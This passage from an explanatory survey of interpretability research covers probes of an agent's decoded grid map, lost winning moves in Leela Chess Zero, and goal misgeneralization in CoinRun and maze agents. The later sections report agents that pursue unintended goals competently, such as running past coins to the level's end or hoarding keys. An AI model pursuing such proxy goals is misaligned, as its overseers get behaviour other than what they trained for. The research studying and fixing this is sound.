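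To decode the map, Arghal and colleagues gave a probe the coordinates of one square and the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason. The probe had to classify the square as agent, goal, wall, open or outside the grid. A small neural network probe was about 70% accurate. On 11 × 11 grids its accuracy was 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. It placed the agent and goal on average less than two squares from their true positions, even on the largest grids, but decoded walls much less accurately.

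Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the map non-linearly. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because their linear probe could not have reproduced a map with scattered walls even if the model encoded it linearly. The probe adds a weighted sum of the activations to a weighted sum of the coordinates, so on any one grid it can give each class only a single unbroken region with straight edges. A separate linear probe for each square, as in the Sokoban studies, would have been a fairer test.

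The researchers then worked out the best moves on each decoded map. If an agent makes 20 wrong moves and 12 of them would be right on its decoded map, the map accounts for 60% of its failures. The average was 57.9%, with a high of 88.4% on grids with few walls and a low of 37.4% in the mazes. If the agent acts on these maps, more than half of its apparent failures are sensible responses to a misread grid.

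There are two reasons to doubt that figure. First, on an open floor, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so a map with the goal in the wrong place will make some wrong moves look right by chance. Repeating the count with maps decoded from unrelated grids would show how many. Second, if the agent followed the decoded map, more of its moves should be right on that map than on the true grid. Across the five grid sizes, however, 86.9% were right on the true grid and only 82.5% on the decoded map.

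Arghal and colleagues attribute the gap to blurred positions in the decoded maps. The probe often marks several neighbouring squares as the goal, and picking only the most likely one loses information. When they allowed several candidate positions, the maps accounted for more of the agent's moves than the true grid did. But allowing more positions lets a map account for more moves whatever the agent is doing, so this improvement doesn't confirm their explanation.

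The interventions also provide little evidence that the agent depends on this map. The researchers copied in activations from a grid where the agent or the goal stood elsewhere. The agent's choices did not change when they did this in a single layer, at the places in the prompt where the probe had read the map. The choices changed only when the researchers replaced the activations in all layers at once, and then only at the grid's own text or immediately before the answer. A language model can refer back to the text of the grid while it reasons, so the decoded map may be a rough summary that later computation hardly uses. Decoding accuracy also fell from about 75% to 60% after the model had reasoned.

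Some of the agent's mistakes don't look like misreadings of the grid. In one set of grids, the researchers included a key that opened nothing. The agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one passed the key, the agent collected it in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. If so, a perfectly accurate map would not have prevented these detours.

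## Good moves found and then dropped in a chess network

An agent can also represent a position correctly and still play badly, like the hypothetical chess agent that detects its weak back rank but takes the free pawn anyway. The best-studied real example comes from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. In thousands of puzzles, its network seems to rank the winning move first in an earlier layer but then plays a different move.

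### Leela's network without the search

The network is a transformer with 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. It keeps a list of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares, and each layer updates these lists in two steps. In the attention step, every square receives information from other squares. Each of the layer's 24 "heads" computes its own weights for how much information each square receives from every other. In the feed-forward step, the network processes each square separately.

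After the last layer, the policy head turns each square's list into two new lists, one for moves that start on the square and one for moves that end there. An ordinary move's score is the dot product of the starting square's first list and the destination square's second list. The value head gives probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss.

Leela learns by self-play, like AlphaZero, and its policy learns to predict how the search divided its visits among the moves. Without search, Leela plays the move with the highest policy probability. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) estimates its Elo rating when playing this way at 2268.

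### How later moves affect the next one

The policy outputs only the next move, so it could rely on patterns such as "checks near an exposed king are often good" without representing the moves that follow. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested this on puzzles that have a single winning line and that a weaker network fails to solve. The player makes the first and third moves of such a line, and the opponent makes the second.

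For each puzzle, they made a second board with a small change, such as an extra pawn, that spoiled the solution but hardly affected the weaker network's choice. They ran Leela on the original board while copying in the activations of one square from the altered board, and measured how far this lowered the log-odds of the correct first move:

log-odds = ln [p / (1 − p)]

Falls from 50% to 14% and from 5.8% to 1% each lower the log-odds by about 1.8, so the measure also works for moves the network gives a low probability.

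In the middle and late layers, the square where the third move lands mattered much more than most others. Head 12 in layer 12 passes information from that square to the square where the first move lands. The network therefore uses information about the move it would make after its opponent's reply. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play and did not test whether Leela compares several.

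Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied how far Leela's look-ahead extends. Cruz labelled puzzles by the squares where successive moves land. In a "112" puzzle, the first two moves land on the same square, because the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and the third lands elsewhere. Copying activations at the fifth move's square clearly affected the first move in 11223 puzzles but had hardly any effect in 11233 puzzles. Probes could read the seventh move only slightly better from Leela than from an untrained network, which suggests that seven moves is near the limit.

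Look-ahead also seems to involve more than one mechanism. Head 12 in layer 12 matters most in puzzles of type 112, while no single head matters much in types 122 and 123. When the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the other moves, copying activations on that square has no clear direct effect, although probes can decode the reply to some extent.

Cruz also examined 609 puzzles with two promising lines. Disturbing the squares that one line depends on often made the network switch to the other, and Cruz concludes that the network considers several lines. The switch alone is weak evidence, since a network that only ranked first moves would also switch to its second-ranked move if the disturbance lowered the score of the top one.

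### Reading a move from every layer

Each layer adds a correction to the lists it receives, so the lists keep roughly the same format throughout the network. Researchers can therefore stop early and pass a middle layer's lists to the policy head, a technique called the logit lens. Because Leela also rescales its lists after every step, Sandmann and colleagues keep the later rescaling and set only the later corrections to zero.

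A simplified example shows how a later layer can reverse a move's lead. Suppose three layers add 2, 1 and −2 to the score of a sacrifice, and 1, 0 and 1 to the score of a retreat. After two layers the scores are 3 and 1, which gives the sacrifice a probability of e³ / (e³ + e¹), or 88%. After the third layer the scores are 1 and 2, and the sacrifice's probability falls to 27%.

To check that the readings make sense, Sandmann and colleagues let the policies from different layers play each other:

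| Policy read after | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 |

Playing strength rises with layer depth, most sharply in the last layers. Until about layer 12, a layer's ranking of the moves has little in common with the final ranking. The last layers therefore change the ranking substantially, usually for the better.

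### A mate in two that the network drops

In one of the puzzles, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check, and deliver mate on the next move. Every other move loses. The network's probabilities for five moves develop as follows:

| Black's move | Layer 0 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1 (wins) | 45.7% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
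| Queen takes h2 | 23.8% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Queen takes g3 | 15.0% | 6.3% | 2.3% | 11.0% | 0.2% |
| Queen retreats to c8 | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| Queen retreats to d7 | under 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |

The 45.7% at layer 0 is very unlikely to come from look-ahead, because at that layer the network favours queen captures in general, including two that lose badly. By layer 12 it distinguishes the winning capture from the losing ones, as would be expected if look-ahead had begun to contribute. At layer 14, however, the most probable move is a quiet retreat.

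Look-ahead still has some influence on the final output. When Sandmann and colleagues removed the single attention weight that connects the third move's square to f1 in head 12 of layer 12, the winning move's final probability fell from 5.8% to 1.0%.

They call such cases forgotten puzzles. From about 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they selected 8,648 in which the correct first move ranked highest at some earlier layer but not at the end. They also required the network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% after the preceding moves had been played. The same filters produced 23,601 puzzles that the network solves. Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead of the solution.

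The earlier tests for look-ahead gave similar results on these puzzles. Copying activations at the third move's square had a clear effect in 85.9% of the puzzles suitable for the test. Probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. The network therefore does not generally lack look-ahead on these puzzles, although the lower probe accuracy means it could be less reliable.

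### Caution as the suspected cause

Sandmann and colleagues suspect that a learned preference for safe play outweighs the solution. They measured such preferences with concepts from Stockfish's old evaluation code. For each legal move m, they computed how much the move changes a concept c, then weighted the changes by the probabilities π(m) that a layer gives the moves:

preference = Σ π(m) × [c(after m) − c(before)]

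Suppose a retreat improves the king's safety by 10 points and a sacrifice worsens it by 30. A layer that gives the retreat 30% and the sacrifice 70% has a preference of −18. If a later layer gives them 90% and 10%, its preference is +6.

Across 10,000 positions from games between chess programs, the early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while the late layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the king and reduce the opponent's threats. This shift alone is not enough to show a flaw, because the later layers also play much better, and good play includes keeping one's pieces and king safe.

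The intervention is stronger evidence. For each concept and layer, the researchers computed the direction v in which a small change to the activations would most increase the final preference. They then added a multiple of it at every square:

h′ = h + α × n × v

Here n is the typical size of the activations in that layer. The best setting, α = −0.5 at layer 13, reduced the network's emphasis on avoiding the opponent's threats. It recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles not used to choose the setting. On 10,000 general puzzles, the network solved 519 it had previously missed and missed 129 it had previously solved, raising the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.5%. Random directions helped much less.

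Steering towards attack as early as layer 2 also worked. In the 240 forgotten puzzles it recovered, the correct move's probability stayed close to its usual values through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log-odds came in the last layer. The early change therefore seems to have weakened whatever demotes the move at the end, as the diagnosis predicts.

But the intervention also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it seems to make the network more likely to play attacking moves whether or not it had already found them. This helps with puzzles because their solutions are so often checks, captures and sacrifices. Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the concepts are just proxies for these types of move. Three of the four safety-related concepts worked better than their link to move types would predict, but the link did account for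 part of the effect. A repair would also have to preserve the network's strength in ordinary games, where most sacrifices are bad.

Another possible explanation is that the training targets favored the safe move. To check this, the researchers ran Leela's self-play search on the forgotten puzzles with its original settings. The search gave the solution 93.1% of the visits on average, so the training target would have been right if these positions had occurred in training. The network apparently applies a preference that works in its training games to positions where that preference fails.

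### Why search finds the move again

Search largely corrects these mistakes, unlike KataGo's mistakes about rings, because Leela's value head usually rates the position as winning once the winning move has been played. In the example, it gives Black a 1.4% chance of winning before the queen captures on f1 and 99.8% afterwards.

The search still has to try the move. At each step it chooses the move with the highest

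Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average value found after the move, P is the policy's probability, N is the number of visits to all moves in the position, and n is the number of visits to this one. The factor c sets the weight of exploration. Before either move has a visit, the retreat to c8 gets more than six times the exploration bonus of the winning capture, because its probability is 37.0% rather than 5.8%.

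Sandmann and colleagues compared the normal engine with one that takes its policy from layer 13. The search budget is measured in positions in the search tree.

| Search budget | Forgotten puzzles solved, final policy | Forgotten puzzles solved, layer 13 policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The zero in the first row follows from how the researchers chose the puzzles. Leaving out the last layer's contribution would be a bad fix, because without search the policy from layer 13 solves only 76.7% of the puzzles the full network gets right.

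### Whether the solutions were really there

A middle layer's activations are input for the next layer, not for the policy head. The activations at layer 12 might encode "there is a forcing capture on f1", which the policy head would turn into "play the capture". In that case, the later layers would be completing an unfinished calculation, sometimes wrongly, rather than discarding a finished solution.

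A trained decoder could translate between the formats, but the usual kind learns to reproduce the network's final output, so it would tend to remove the disagreements that Sandmann and colleagues want to study. They therefore avoid training one. They report that another reasonable way of handling the later layers' constant terms changes the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer. This makes that choice less of a concern but doesn't show that the readings are correct. A decoder trained to predict the search's choices in ordinary positions would be a more independent check, though it might compute some of the answer itself.

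The value head's estimates don't show whether the network found the win in forgotten puzzles. Before the solution is played, the value head gives the player an average winning chance of 21.6% in these puzzles, compared with 63.0% in solved ones. The low value could mean that the network never found the win, but the value head learns to predict the results of Leela's own play, so it should also give a low value when the policy is likely to miss the move. The average of its values after every legal move, weighted by the policy's probabilities, is almost the same, at 23.0%.

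Interventions on look-ahead are more informative. The researchers took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which look-ahead was detectable and the correct move still ranked first at layer 13. Removing a single look-ahead weight from an attention head in layer 12 cost the move its top rank in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% when they removed all the head's other weights instead. Also removing the corresponding weight in a second head raised the figure to 44.4%. These figures are minimums because the information may also travel by other paths. The results show that a substantial share of the dropped solutions depend on look-ahead, but not how many of the rest are lucky guesses.

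A puzzle can easily count as forgotten by chance, because the correct move only has to lead at one earlier layer, even one that plays like a beginner. Most of the solutions are checks or captures, which the early layers tend to rank highly anyway. The typical drop is also much smaller than in the worked example. In the median forgotten puzzle, the correct move's probability is 26.2% at layer 13 and 15.9% at the end. One could estimate the role of chance by counting how often losing sacrifices of the same kind lead in a middle layer before the network rightly drops them.

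The diagnosis that the network finds the correct move and then drops it is therefore convincing for positions like the mate in two, where that move becomes dominant as look-ahead takes effect but then collapses. It is less convincing for the full set of 8,648 positions.

### One missed mate traced through sparse features

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* studies BT4, a larger Leela network that finds 99.6% of mates in one and 70.7% of mates in five without search. It breaks down the network's computations with transcoders for the feed-forward steps and a similar sparse module, called Lorsa, for attention. This approach does not require reading moves from middle layers. Each module has 16,384 features, of which 30 are active on any square.

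The replacements are approximate. They explain more than 60% of the variation in the original outputs in every layer, with lower figures for attention in the middle layers. To trace a move, the researchers remove features from the real network one at a time, keep those that most affect the move's probability, and link them by their effects on one another. This method therefore measures effects on Leela itself, but the resulting map may omit anything the features fail to capture.

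In the main example, White can checkmate at once by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%. Its highest-rated move, at 35.8%, takes a knight on g7 with a pawn and gives check. Exchanging queens on d7 gets 26.1%.

The tracing suggests that the network represents the relevant facts correctly. Three attention features carry information about White's d3 bishop to h7, where the bishop supports the queen. Another feature marks the squares that a black rook defends, and correctly leaves out h7. When the researchers copied that feature's activation to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn, the probability of the mate fell to 9.3%.

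White's own pawn on g2 makes the network less likely to choose the mate, even though the pawn has no part in it. Removing the pawn from the board raised the probability of the mate to 91.7%, and switching off the feature that detects the pawn raised it to 90.6%. The researchers attribute this to "defensive fixation", in which the network treats the position as secure because the pawn protects White's queen on h3, and so becomes less sensitive to the immediate win.

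The network's choice clearly depends on the pawn, but the reason is unclear. There really is a pawn on g2, so switching off the pawn feature introduces an error rather than correcting one, and that error happens to favour the right move. More direct tests of the proposed cause had small effects. Strongly suppressing a feature linked to the queen's protection raised the probability of the mate by only 3.6 percentage points, a small part of the rise of about 62 points. The move the network preferred is also a capture with check, which is not a particularly cautious alternative.

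This is the only error the study traces in detail. BT4 chooses the right move in the study's four other examples, which are a defence against mate, a check that also stops a threat, a knight sacrifice leading to mate, and a difficult middlegame sacrifice. Given its success rate, the network misses about one in every 250 mate-in-one positions, and a single traced case cannot show whether the other misses have the same cause.

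## Wrong goals and false perceptions in CoinRun and maze agents

Some agents play skilfully but pursue the wrong goal, like the hypothetical chess agent that guards its first row only against queens. Researchers have found real cases in video games, where they can move one object and watch where the agent goes.

### The coin and the cheese

In the video game CoinRun, the player runs and jumps through a level, avoiding enemies, saws and lava, to reach a coin. A program generates each level at random, but the coin is always at the far right, next to a wall. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right end of the level, generally ignoring the coin on the way.

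This is goal misgeneralization: competent pursuit, in new situations, of a goal that matched the intended one only in training. An agent that ran into the first saw would instead have failed by losing its skill. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two failures by comparing two explanations of an agent's path, that it is heading for some goal or that it is following an arbitrary policy with no goal. Goal misgeneralization requires a low reward and a path that the first explanation fits better. In a small grid world, a path to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with 6.7% for a path that got stuck after the starting point moved.

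Collecting the coin is weak evidence that an agent is aiming for it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent could have scored higher because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The same thing happened in mazes where a mouse looks for cheese. After training with the cheese always in the top-right corner, the mouse went to that corner wherever the cheese was. In another game, the agent earned rewards by opening chests with keys, and the training levels had twice as many chests as keys. The agent learned to pursue the keys themselves, which were only a means to opening chests. When keys outnumbered chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

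### Two wrong goals in one agent

The CoinRun agent could be following the rule "move right" or heading for the end wall. To test which, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept running right every time. But its value output was highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to that output. The policy and the value output therefore reflected different wrong goals. A diagnosis based on the value output alone would have wrongly identified reaching the wall as the agent's goal.

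The agent might also run past the coin because it doesn't register that the coin is there. Arghal and colleagues note that gaps between an agent's internal model and its real environment limit what behaviour can reveal about goals. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) found some evidence of such a gap. The researchers trained a second program to decide at each step whether to leave the agent in control or hand over to an expert that could find misplaced coins. When this program received the screen image, it called the expert 11.4% of the time if the coin was present and never if it was absent. When it received only the activations of the agent's second-to-last layer, the figures were 6.1% and 13.4%, and it tended to call the expert near ledges, wherever the coin was.

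Trinh and colleagues looked at only one late layer, which is not enough to support their suggestion that the agent does not represent the coin at all. Concepts can be harder to read in late layers than in early ones, as some were in AlphaZero. Their second program also learned to win coins, which does not require detecting them. A direct test would probe every layer for the coin.

### Reading a CoinRun network

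In 2020, researchers found a coin detector in the middle of a different CoinRun network, which had also trained with the coin at the end of every level. This network has five convolutional layers and no memory, so it chooses each action from one small image. Since the coin is the only reward, the network's value output estimates the chance of completing the level, with a slight discount for delay.

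The researchers wanted to know which hidden activations raise or lower this estimate. They used a method called integrated gradients:

attribution = a ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα

Here a is the list of activations in one layer, and F computes the value output from them. The gradient ∇F measures how sensitive the output is to each activation. The integral averages this sensitivity as the activations grow from zero to their actual size, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.

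Suppose F multiplies two activations, 2 and 3. The average sensitivities are 1.5 and 1, so the attributions are 2 × 1.5 = 3 and 3 × 1 = 3, which add up to the output, 6. Using only the final sensitivities, 3 and 2, would give attributions of 6 and 6, which add up to 12, twice the output.

The researchers then applied matrix factorisation, the technique McGrath and colleagues used on AlphaZero, to the attributions from a few thousand images. This reduced a layer's 32 channels to a few recurring patterns, which they named by looking at where in the images each was strongest. When they used four patterns for the third layer, one marked coins, one saws, one enemies moving left, and one the agent or enemies moving right. Unlike an ordinary sparse autoencoder, this method favours objects that affect the value output.

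Coins usually raised the value and enemies lowered it, but some attributions had an unexpected sign. The researchers suspect that correlations in the levels are the cause. Coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so if the value should rise by 2 points there, the network could add 1 for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both solutions work equally well in training and differ only once someone moves the coin.

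### Failures and objects that were not there

The agent failed about one level in 200. The researchers examined some of these failures step by step and could usually explain them. In one, an enemy moved in front of a saw, and the agent, which had no memory, drifted in mid-air too far towards the hidden saw. In another, the platform where it was about to land had moved below the visible area. The agent would have needed memory, not a better saw detector, to avoid the first failure, because the saw was missing from the image.

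The network also detected objects that were not there. The researchers found these errors by looking for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the value output had predicted. In one case, a curved yellow-brown background shape next to a wall activated the coin pattern, and the value rose from 95% to 98%. In another, the crouching agent itself activated the saw pattern, and the value fell from 94% to 85%. Each error lasted a single step and did not affect the agent's behaviour.

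*Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) looks for similar errors in networks that control robots, where they do contribute to failures. It uses a sparse autoencoder and sorts the features by whether they are more strongly associated with hallucination failures or with clean successes. This association can identify features that may cause failures, but it doesn't show that they do.

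### Blinding the agent to one obstacle

The CoinRun researchers tested their interpretation with ablations. They made these permanent by editing the next layer's weights to cancel a pattern's direction. In this way they made one network blind to saws and another blind to enemies moving left, then tested each on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels failed, by cause.

| Network | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
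|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to saws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible saws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Each edit caused the predicted kind of failure and few others, which is strong evidence that the network uses these patterns. Failures from enemies moving right also increased after the second edit, probably because enemies can change direction.

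The edits only partly blinded the agent to saws. Editing out the saw pattern had about 39% of the effect of making the saws invisible, and repeating the procedure raised this to only about 50% before other abilities suffered, so the network must have other ways to detect saws. The edits only made the agent worse, and the researchers left open whether similar edits could improve one.

### Diverse levels and readable features

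The researchers found readable patterns only in networks trained on many different levels. They propose that features become interpretable, at a given level of abstraction, if and only if training is diverse enough at that level. With few levels, a network can memorise them without learning what a saw looks like in general. One network trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each level took, using irrelevant background objects.

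To test the hypothesis, they trained two networks for each number of levels, and two researchers judged how many of the features made sense. The table gives averages.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% |
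| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% |

The trend is clear, but the judgements were subjective. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. They could also partly guess how many levels a network had trained on, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. The researchers call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

The coin is at the end of every level, so even 100,000 levels don't vary its position. The network still had a readable coin pattern, so finding such a pattern doesn't show that the coin is the agent's goal. Varying the coin's position helps the agent learn the right goal. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent improved greatly when 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for an agent to collect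 them anywhere.

### Channels that track the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied the internal workings of one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In its training mazes, the cheese was somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. In new mazes, the agent, a mouse, sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the top-right corner.

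A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that roughly lines up with the maze. By moving the cheese and watching the activations, the team found 11 channels that track it. They then replaced these channels' activations with those from other mazes and checked the mouse's most probable action at the fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. Across 200 mazes, this action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

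A second measurement, taken over all the squares of 30 mazes, gave a less clear result. Copying the channels from random mazes changed the action probabilities by 1.26% on average, and copying them from mazes with the cheese in the same place still changed them by 0.88%, so the channels seem to carry information besides the cheese's position.

The team could also redirect the mouse by setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to a high value. The mouse then often walked towards the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this, they took the probability of each step on the direct path to a target and computed the geometric mean:

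(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

In 13 × 13 mazes, the mouse's average probability per step of following the path to the target was 0.647 with channel 55 edited and 0.695 with all 11 channels edited. At 0.695 per step, the mouse would follow a ten-step path without deviating only 2.6% of the time. Placing real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, which suggests that the network has other ways to track cheese.

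### What the cheese vector removes

Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector" by placing the mouse at its starting square and subtracting the layer's activations without cheese from those with cheese. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, a longer account by the same team, gives an example for a layer with two activations. If the activations are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the vector is (1, 1). The team subtracted this vector at every later step, so activations of (4, 2) would become (3, 1).

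In 100 mazes, subtracting the vector made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the fork. Adding it had no effect, which fits better with the vector representing "there is cheese here" than how much the mouse wants cheese, because a network that has already detected the cheese would change little if given the same information again. The vector also worked in other mazes only if their cheese was within about two squares of its position in the original maze. The channels are therefore better described as encoding where the cheese is than as encoding a desire for it. This account is incomplete, since in some mazes the mouse behaved differently after the subtraction than it did when there was no cheese.

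### When the mouse goes to the corner

Mini and colleagues analyzed 5,239 runs through mazes with a fork to find out why the mouse sometimes passes the cheese by, since knowing where the network encodes the cheese does not explain this. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the runs, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A logistic regression on three distances was right 82.4% of the time, with a little over a third fewer errors.

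The most informative distance was from the cheese to the top-right corner, where the cheese used to be. The closer the cheese was to that corner, the more likely the mouse was to go for it. The number of steps from the fork to the cheese also mattered, and so did the straight-line distance. An ideal agent would ignore the straight-line distance because the mouse cannot walk through walls. The team infers that cheese attracts the mouse more when it is visually close.

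The evidence for this third factor is weak. Leaving it out lowers the accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. Its coefficient is −0.516 in this regression but +0.523 in one with six distances, and it is zero for three of the related networks the team examined.

The interventions don't settle the question either. The team built a second vector by comparing mazes with and without a path to the extreme top-right corner. Adding it drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. According to the longer account, the mouse's goals are more complex than "cheese" and "corner", since in some mazes it goes to neither.

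The study therefore explains how information about the cheese reaches the decision, but not how the network weighs it against the corner. To diagnose the flaw, researchers could compare the 11 channels in mazes where the mouse takes the cheese and similar ones where it does not. If the channels mark the cheese equally well in both, the network detects the cheese but gives more weight to the corner. If they mark it poorly where the mouse ignores it, the network perceives the maze incorrectly.

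### The same training with a different seed

All the findings about channel 55 come from one trained network, and training depends on a random seed, a number that sets the network's starting weights and the levels it trains on. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) shows how much the result of training can change with a new seed.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek started from another result by Langosco and colleagues, whose agent had learned to find a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time, as if it had learned to follow colour more than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. In each of their main experiments, they compared 100 agents that differed only in the random seed.

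Most of these agents also preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many preferred the line, while others preferred the gem. This is probably because a digital image has separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and the green. An agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel. If it relies on red, it may barely detect a green line, so it goes for the gem.

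On black backgrounds, an agent's preference between red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference between a yellow gem and a red line (R² = 0.56). The channel is therefore an important but partial explanation.

*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) suggests how chance could settle such a choice. In its mathematical model of language-model training, when several policies earn the same top reward, the one that starts ahead extends its lead. A small initial advantage for the red channel might grow in the same way, though nobody seems to have tested this in the maze agents.

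A diagnosis of one network may not hold for a retrained copy, even if every intervention confirms it. If a quarter of retrained agents lacked the flaw, the chance that ten would all have it would be 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%, so ten consistent runs are fairly good evidence that the flaw is common. Rare exceptions are much harder to rule out. Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, Ramanauskas and Şimşek found only one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. At that rate, it would take about 1,500 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such agent.

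### Goals left over from earlier training

Goals also depend on the order of training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) describes maze agents trained to reach an object of a given colour and shape. Most were then trained again with a different object. Brown and Young tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects and found fairly consistent preferences. They gave every object a score, and for 89.73% of the pairs not used for the scoring, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often.

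Values learned in the first stage persisted after the second. Brown and Young model this by giving each feature, such as "red" or "ring", a value. In the simplest version, where all features are equally easy to learn, training changes the values w as follows:

w_new = w + [(T − φ · w) / (φ · φ)] φ

Here φ has a 1 for each feature of the goal object and a 0 for the rest, and T is the total value that training aims for. Training therefore divides the shortfall equally among the goal's features. With T = 4, an agent that learns to find a red cross and then a red ring ends up with these values:

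| Stage | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| After the red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 |

This agent would prefer a blue cross to a blue ring, even though it trained on rings more recently. "Red" already supplied half of the required value, so "ring" had less to gain. The real agents showed the same pattern when their two goals shared a feature. The full model also allows for some features being easier to learn than others, and for training on one feature affecting another. It predicted the agents' preferences better than the alternatives, but a version that ignored the order of training did nearly as well.

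Shape mattered more than colour in these agents, unlike in the agent that chose the yellow gem. The colours may explain the difference, since the training goals were black, red or blue, which have no colour channels in common, whereas yellow and red share the red channel. Brown and Young trained only one agent per training sequence, so their results don't show how much each finding depends on the seed. They also did not look inside the networks. Their method can suggest which wrong goals to test for when diagnosing an agent, such as one left over from an earlier stage of training.

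### Training on the levels that reveal the wrong goal

Standard training does little to correct a wrong goal that rarely reduces an agent's reward. If the cheese is outside the corner in one of every 1,000 levels, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.1% of the possible reward. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) measured how common such levels have to be for agents to learn the right goal. When levels were sampled at random, the threshold was about 10% in two of the three games, while 1% was enough in the third.

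Their alternative is to train more often on levels where the agent has high regret:

regret = best possible return − the agent's return

In a level with the cheese in the corner, the corner-seeking mouse's regret is zero. If the cheese is elsewhere and the mouse misses it, the regret equals the full reward, so the method selects that level for more training without anyone having to know in advance what the wrong goal is.

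The most advanced version learned the right goal in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 could reveal a wrong goal, the lowest non-zero share tested. But it relied on a separate program that computed the best possible return for each level. When it had to estimate that return from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than random sampling in the game with keys and chests. The method also needs some levels that reveal the wrong goal, and the reward in those levels must be correct. KataGo's training against successive attackers similarly concentrated on its failures, but KataGo remained vulnerable to new kinds of ring.

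## Agents built to decide through named concepts

Nobody designed the maze agent's network for people to read, so Mini and colleagues had to search its channels for the ones that track the cheese. Researchers can instead build an agent that first works out a list of named concepts, called a concept bottleneck, and then chooses its action from that list alone.

### Two functions and the list between them

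Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent of this kind as two functions:

c = g(s)

a = π(c)

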